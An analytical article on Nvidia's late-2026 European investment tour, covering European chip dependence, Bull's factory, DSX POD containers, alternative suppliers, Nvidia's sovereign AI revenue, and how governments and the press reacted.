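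Tuoi Tre News reports that European-made components account for 70% of the machines Bull is building, up from 20 to 30% five years ago. It is unclear whether this share is measured by number, weight or value. A rack contains thousands of cables, pipes, pumps and metal parts, so European suppliers could provide most of the components while Nvidia received most of the money. The figure is for the factory's current orders, and the share could be lower for Nvidia's systems.

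Bull's most useful asset may be that it isn't tied to Nvidia. Its factory can use Nvidia, AMD, Intel or European processors, depending on what the customer wants. Bull has won 15 of the 18 contracts tendered by EuroHPC, the body that buys supercomputers for Europe, so its engineers regularly work with different designs. If Nvidia refused to sell to Europe, Bull could build AMD machines instead. If America banned exports of all advanced chips, Bull could still build the cabinets but would have very few chips to put in them.

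### The products Nvidia showed in Berlin

At GTC Berlin, Nvidia offered to take over more of the work of building a data centre, mainly through DSX POD, a standard design for containers full of AI equipment. Nvidia provides the design, and its partners manufacture, adapt, deliver and support the containers. According to Nvidia's technical blog (NVIDIA, 2026), partners install and test the computers, cables and liquid cooling in a factory while other workers prepare the foundations and power supply at the site.

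*Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that each container holds seven Vera Rubin racks, or 504 GPUs. It also holds about 20 kilometres of copper cable to link the GPUs within each rack, and another 17 kilometres of networking cable. Nvidia says installation at a prepared site can take as little as 14 days instead of six months.

At $4 per GPU-hour, a fully rented container would earn about $48,000 a day, so opening five and a half months earlier would bring in around $8 million. But the 14 days begin only when the site is ready, so using a container doesn't shorten the wait for permits and a grid connection.

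Kerravala thinks the design best suits sites of a few hundred megawatts, which he says is the scale of Europe's neoclouds, telecoms companies and sovereign AI projects. It should help smaller operators compete with hyperscalers, which have large teams to design their own data centres. But the racks, network and cooling would be built to Nvidia's specifications, so an operator that installed many of these containers might have to rebuild much of its site before it could use another company's chips. Nvidia says conventional construction remains an option.

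The "full-stack" sovereign offer combines the chips with Nvidia's open-weight models. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists models for language, robotics, business data, biology and quantum computing. European partners, including Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs, contribute to Nemotron, Nvidia's family of language models.

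French public bodies may soon use Nemotron widely. Ives reports that two French companies, Linagora and Docaposte, won a framework agreement for Twake.ai, an office-software service built on Nemotron. More than 2,500 public organisations can buy through the agreement, and Twake.ai is the only "sovereign" digital workplace it lists.

The French sovereign service's reliance on an American model is one of the easier dependencies to manage. Linagora can keep a copy of the weights and continue to use them if Nvidia abandons the project. It could also switch to one of Mistral's models, which would require some testing but wouldn't require building anything new. The chips that underlie the full-stack offer are much harder to replace.

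*Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction* (Tsai, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument in Berlin that Europe needed to produce AI as well as consume it. Under the full-stack offer, a country could do this quickly by running Nvidia's models on Nvidia's chips in containers built to Nvidia's design. It would have local jobs, control of its data and a working service, but its engineers would learn less about how to do without Nvidia.

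### Is there an Airbus for AI chips?

AMD is the closest alternative for an operator that wants to own its hardware. Its GPUs do the same kind of work, and its programming software, ROCm, is largely open source. Finnish researchers and the startup Silo AI have trained open language models on the AMD chips in LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland. Bull is using AMD chips for Alice Recoque, a €554 million machine it is building for France.

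AMD's main weakness is software. Developers have written programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform since 2007, and many of these programs need changes and testing before they run well on AMD chips. A large laboratory can afford this work, but a 20-person startup may prefer to pay more for Nvidia chips. AMD gives Europe a second supplier and some bargaining power on price, but it doesn't protect Europe from the US government, which could restrict both companies' exports with the same rule.

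Google's and Amazon's chips are good enough for leading models, since Anthropic uses both on a large scale. But European customers mostly rent them in the two companies' clouds, so they would still depend on an American operator, which sovereign AI was supposed to prevent. This makes the chips a worse choice than Nvidia's by Huang's definition.

The French company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers. Its first, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor with 80 cores and can't replace thousands of GPUs for training a large model. The French cloud company OVHcloud is trying to train a leading model on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany built by Bull. JUPITER's design uses Rhea1 for general computing and about 24,000 Nvidia chips for AI.

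Even Rhea1 isn't strictly independent. It uses core designs from Arm, a British company with a Japanese owner, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei by restricting factories that use American equipment. The United States could threaten a European designer in the same way.

| Supplier | How a European operator usually gets the chips | Main problem for independence |
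|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Buys them | One dominant supplier, under US export law |
| AMD | Buys them | Also under US export law, with less software |
| Google and Amazon | Rents them in the maker's cloud | The American supplier also runs the service |
| SiPearl | Buys them as part of a supercomputer | Not a substitute for GPUs |
| Huawei | Imports them from China | Limited supply and the risk of American penalties |

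Huawei's Ascend chips would protect Europe from an American ban, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could break American export rules. That would worry any European company with business in the United States. China also wants the chips for its own developers, and a government that fears pressure from Washington has little reason to feel safer relying on Beijing.

Chinese models are a more practical option than Chinese chips. Days before Huang arrived in Paris, Alibaba's chairman made a similar pitch for open-source AI in Turin. Alibaba can't withdraw its open-weight Qwen models from Europeans who have already downloaded them. Like Nvidia, it has something else to sell, which is cloud computing. A European company could easily run Qwen on Nvidia's GPUs.

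Europe does not yet have its own rival to Nvidia in AI chips, as it has Airbus to rival Boeing. AMD comes closest commercially, but it is also American. Europe does have strong leverage through the Dutch company ASML, whose machines TSMC needs to make Nvidia's most advanced chips. An American president who cut Europe off would have to consider how the Dutch might retaliate. That makes a complete ban less likely, but it wouldn't help a European company whose order Nvidia had put at the back of the queue.

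### What sovereign AI is worth to Nvidia

Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Highlight Durable AI Infrastructure Demand* reports that Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue exceeded $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and that Britain, France and the Netherlands were among the five countries that contributed most. That was about 14% of the $215.9 billion in total revenue that NVIDIA (2026) reported for the year. At that rate, Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue matches its new $2 billion European investment in about three and a half weeks.

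The $30 billion is hard to check because Nvidia doesn't report sovereign AI revenue separately. It divides data-centre revenue between hyperscalers and a broad group of AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Nvidia could count government supercomputers as sovereign, or private clouds such as Telekom's, or both. The list also includes the Netherlands, where Nebius is based. If Nvidia counts sales to Nebius, some of the "sovereign" chips may be in the United States.

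The claim about hyperscalers is easier to test. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, and secwatch.observer's summary of the filing attributes $60.1 billion of that to hyperscalers. Their share was therefore

$60.1 / 107.6 \approx 56\%,$

slightly more than Nolan's "roughly half". The growth rates in the same summary imply that it was about 69% a year earlier. Sales to everyone else nearly tripled over the year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%.

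Nvidia was therefore already becoming less dependent on hyperscalers before Huang's tour, although its other customers include neoclouds with shaky finances. Governments and national telecoms companies are more attractive customers because they can usually borrow cheaply and are unlikely to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon have done.

European buyers have some room to negotiate because Nvidia wants their business. They could ask for spare parts stored in Europe, software licences that don't expire, and access to the source code if Nvidia stops supporting the software. They could also order part of each large system from AMD, even if it costs somewhat more, to keep engineers who know how to use AMD's chips. Nvidia has little need to agree to such terms while it can sell every chip it makes, so a buyer would probably get better terms when demand for chips is weak.

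## How governments, founders, investors and the press responded

Leaders in Paris, Stockholm and Berlin welcomed Huang warmly in October. Seven weeks after receiving him, Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe relied too heavily on Nvidia.

### The welcome from governments

Nvidia supplied the account of what Macron and Huang discussed on 13 October, according to 金融界's *黄仁勋又出手了，英伟达拟再砸20亿美元加码欧洲AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Macron afterwards mentioned a Franco-German research initiative that Nvidia would support. France does not appear to have offered Nvidia public money or a change in the law in return.

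France's economy minister compared the AI revolution to the Gold Rush, Basu reports. Without the rest of the speech, this could be encouragement to hurry or a warning about speculation. The comparison is slightly awkward for a host to make, because most of the prospectors who went to California after 1848 found little gold, while some of the merchants who sold them shovels got rich. Nvidia resembles those merchants because it sells chips to AI companies, although it also owns stakes in startups.

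Germany went further than France by signing a declaration of intent with Nvidia. Two ministries signed it on 19 October, according to n-tv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). Such declarations record what both sides hope to do and normally commit neither to spending anything. *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's blog gave a fuller description than the economy ministry did. About a dozen German companies were due to take part, including Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), an article on a website that presents Germany to foreigners. The article mentions no public budget for the project.

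Merz had reasons to want Huang at the summit that had little to do with the size of Nvidia's investments. German carmakers, chemical companies and engineering firms face strong foreign competition, and Merz is under pressure to revive growth. Before the summit, he said it was also about "the message investors are sending out". Huang heads the world's most valuable chip company, so his attendance could send a stronger message than that of most other guests.

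The nearly $1 billion that Nvidia says it invested in Germany over the past year is less than 0.5% of the more than €200 billion that Made for Germany says its members invested in the country in 2025. Siemens and Deutsche Bank founded the group, which includes about 150 companies and investors. It also estimated up to €4.1 trillion of potential investment in AI, energy and defence by 2035, though much of that may never be invested.

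Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, came closest to Huang's position on regulation. "If we overregulate AI, it's not going to happen here," she told the Stockholm audience, according to DIGITIMES. Merz had asked Huang for advice on good rules and then called for common ones, while Busch started from the danger of having too many. She still wanted some rules, and hoped Sweden would lead Europe in finding an "innovative regulatory framework". The DIGITIMES article reads much like Nvidia publicity, so it may leave out parts of her speech that were less convenient for the company.

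Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised Nvidia's support for safety research, which was the donated part of the London programme. Butcher expects the donation to buy Nvidia goodwill with the British government, whose AI Security Institute could strongly influence the global debate on AI safety. Nvidia is also putting money into Prince William's Earthshot Prize for environmental projects, and Butcher suggests that a company could hardly be more aligned with the British state.

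Eleven months before the tour, the European Commission had proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the proposal can't have been a concession in return for the new investments.

### Founders, investors and the public

The people who praised the tour most warmly often had something to gain from it. Doctolib's chief executive, whose company was about to receive capital from Nvidia, welcomed the money as a way to hire faster. Marcus Wallenberg, who appeared with Huang in Stockholm, chairs a company that had just helped build a supercomputer with Nvidia's chips. Their opinions may be sincere, but they are weak evidence that the deals are good for Europe as a whole.

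Spotify founder Daniel Ek, speaking on the same stage, was just as enthusiastic. He said hardly a week passed without his company learning something it had thought impossible, and he told people from slower industries that the change would reach them too. He was praising AI in general, and his remarks did not address whether Doctolib had chosen the right investor.

On social media, some people hailed the tour as a turning point for British, French or German technology, "perhaps dazzled by the complimentary wine", as Butcher put it. Butcher links to eight such posts, including one from the Mayor of London's account and one from Butcher's own. Eight posts can't show how common this enthusiasm was, especially since people who attend a party are more likely to post about it than people who don't.

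Butcher was mostly sceptical about motive, but the column ends more gently, half-joking that nobody would criticise Huang if he improved humanity's chances of survival. Like the investor Nathan Benaich in 2025, Butcher had doubts about Nvidia's power but also wanted to see European startups get money.

Public opposition to AI was growing when Huang arrived, according to the Bloomberg report that 金融界 summarises. People worried about developers losing control of their models and about the environmental effects of data centres that use huge amounts of electricity, and more of them were calling for limits. These worries bear more on Nvidia's equipment sales than on its purchases of stakes in companies such as Pigment, because Huang wants European countries to build such data centres.

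### Why Nvidia's share price is a poor guide

The share price may look like a neutral verdict on the tour, but the sums involved are far too small for that. With Nvidia worth about $5.7 trillion, the promised investment was

$2 / 5{,}700 \approx 0.035\%$

of its market value. A 1% move in the shares, which is an ordinary day for a technology company, adds or removes $57 billion, or more than 28 times the promised sum. Nvidia also gets shares in return for its money. If it pays a fair price for them, the purchases should leave its own value almost unchanged.

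Investors could have cared more about future sales. BÖRSE ONLINE's *Merz und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026), a story from the German financial news agency dpa-AFX, appeared beside a price-earnings ratio of about 27 for Nvidia, so its shares cost 27 times its annual profit per share. At that ratio, about $2.1 billion of extra profit a year would justify a 1% rise in the share price. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit in the October quarter, so it would need roughly $3.7 billion of extra annual sales. The startups won't provide that much, but a few governments building large data centres could, since it is only about an eighth of Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue.

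Even then, it would be hard to attribute a rise in Nvidia's shares to the tour. CoreWeave's shares plunged the day after the Paris event, and the same fears about AI debt could have moved Nvidia's. Economists try to separate such effects with an event study, which estimates how a share usually moves with the market, subtracts that from its actual movement, and checks whether the remainder is unusual. If Nvidia's shares typically moved 2% a day for company-specific reasons, an effect of 0.035% would be too small to detect.

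Neither Basu nor the dpa-AFX story links the European investments to a change in Nvidia's share price. Basu describes the Berlin keynote as a chance for Huang to calm investors, which is a possible motive for giving it but not evidence that it worked.

### What the press led with

Coverage differed by country mostly because each country's reporters led with the local part of the tour. The table compares seven accounts.

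| Source | Country or readership | Led with | Main sum of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecourrier.vn, from AFP | French-language | Doctolib and the three other French startups | At least $8 billion, plus $2 billion |
| Euronews | Europe | France's own path in AI | Almost $10 billion |
| Butcher | Britain | Nvidia's motives | $250 million of compute |
| Dagens PS, from TT | Sweden | The Wallenberg companies' supercomputer | More than 1 billion kronor |
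| BÖRSE ONLINE, from dpa-AFX | Germany | Cooperation with the government | Almost $1 billion in Germany |
| Stanciuc | European technology readers | Cooperation with the German government | Nearly $10 billion |
| Basu | United States | Nvidia's worldwide strategy | Roughly $10 billion |

The $2 billion was hardly news in Germany, where the dpa-AFX story gave only the German figure and left out both the $2 billion and the European total. The billion in Swedish headlines was the cost, in kronor, of a computer that Swedish companies had built for themselves, so a reader skimming the headline could easily have mistaken a sale by Nvidia for an investment. American reporters had no local startup to write about, which may be why Basu and Nolan focused more on what Nvidia wanted from the trip.

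The "nearly $10 billion" figure spread quickly. Euronews' *As the US and China race ahead in AI* (2026) used "almost $10 billion" in its summary on the morning of 14 October, less than a day after Huang gave the $8 billion and $2 billion figures separately. Either Nvidia was already presenting them as one sum, or someone at Euronews added them up. Le Monde Informatique attributed the same total to Nvidia the next day, so the first explanation is slightly more likely.

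Some reporters treated the figures more carefully than others. Hürriyet Daily News attributed the $2 billion to Huang, and dpa-AFX wrote that the German figure came from Nvidia itself. Euronews, Stanciuc and Basu stated the European total as fact. Stanciuc also called it a "commitment" and wrote that Nvidia intended to invest in the four German startups as part of it, so by this account at least some of the money was unspent on 20 October. Butcher was the most careful, telling readers to take the sums circulating in London with "a large pinch of salt".

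None of these reporters could have checked the total properly, because Nvidia had published no breakdown, and they could have said so more often. Repetition also made the figures look better supported than they were. For example, stories in three outlets all relied on what Huang said in Paris. Bloomberg reported it, the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised Bloomberg, and 金融界 took its story from IT之家.

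### Huang's return and Macron's warning

Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board at first rejected his offer to come back. On 23 November it reinstated him as president and chief executive, according to ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said this was in the best interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers.

Venture investors and founders had expected Nvidia to make fewer deals with Huang gone. His return eleven days later weakens that doubt about the European investments, but it doesn't settle whether Nvidia will complete the October purchases or at what price. Huang also had less time for startups while several congressional committees were investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China. On 1 December he told Congress that, to his knowledge, he had passed no confidential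 information to the woman.

The way Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's CEO gave Europeans a new reason to worry about dependence. President Trump had called for the reinstatement and said his intervention was "very important", according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said. Trump likes to take credit, and the board gave its own reasons, so he may have exaggerated his influence. But if he was even partly right, the White House can influence who runs Europe's main supplier of AI chips, as well as where the company may export them.

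On the day Huang spoke to Congress, Macron warned in comments to the news site Politico that Europe was "very, very dependent" on Nvidia, as trend's *Macron warnt vor Abhängigkeit von Nvidia* (2026) reports. He said that anyone building data centres today needs the company. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (2026), Europe has begun to buy comparable equipment from other firms but remains very dependent on Nvidia, so Macron wants to "de-risk" the European model by using more suppliers.

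Macron declined to discuss the scandal and praised Huang's "impressive" career. He also said that Huang posed no security threat to France but asked the United States to clarify its concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat* (2026).

The warning and the October welcome are more compatible than they may seem. A French startup can take Nvidia's money while French data centres buy some of their chips from AMD, and Macron could reasonably want both. State-owned Bull could build machines for either firm's chips.
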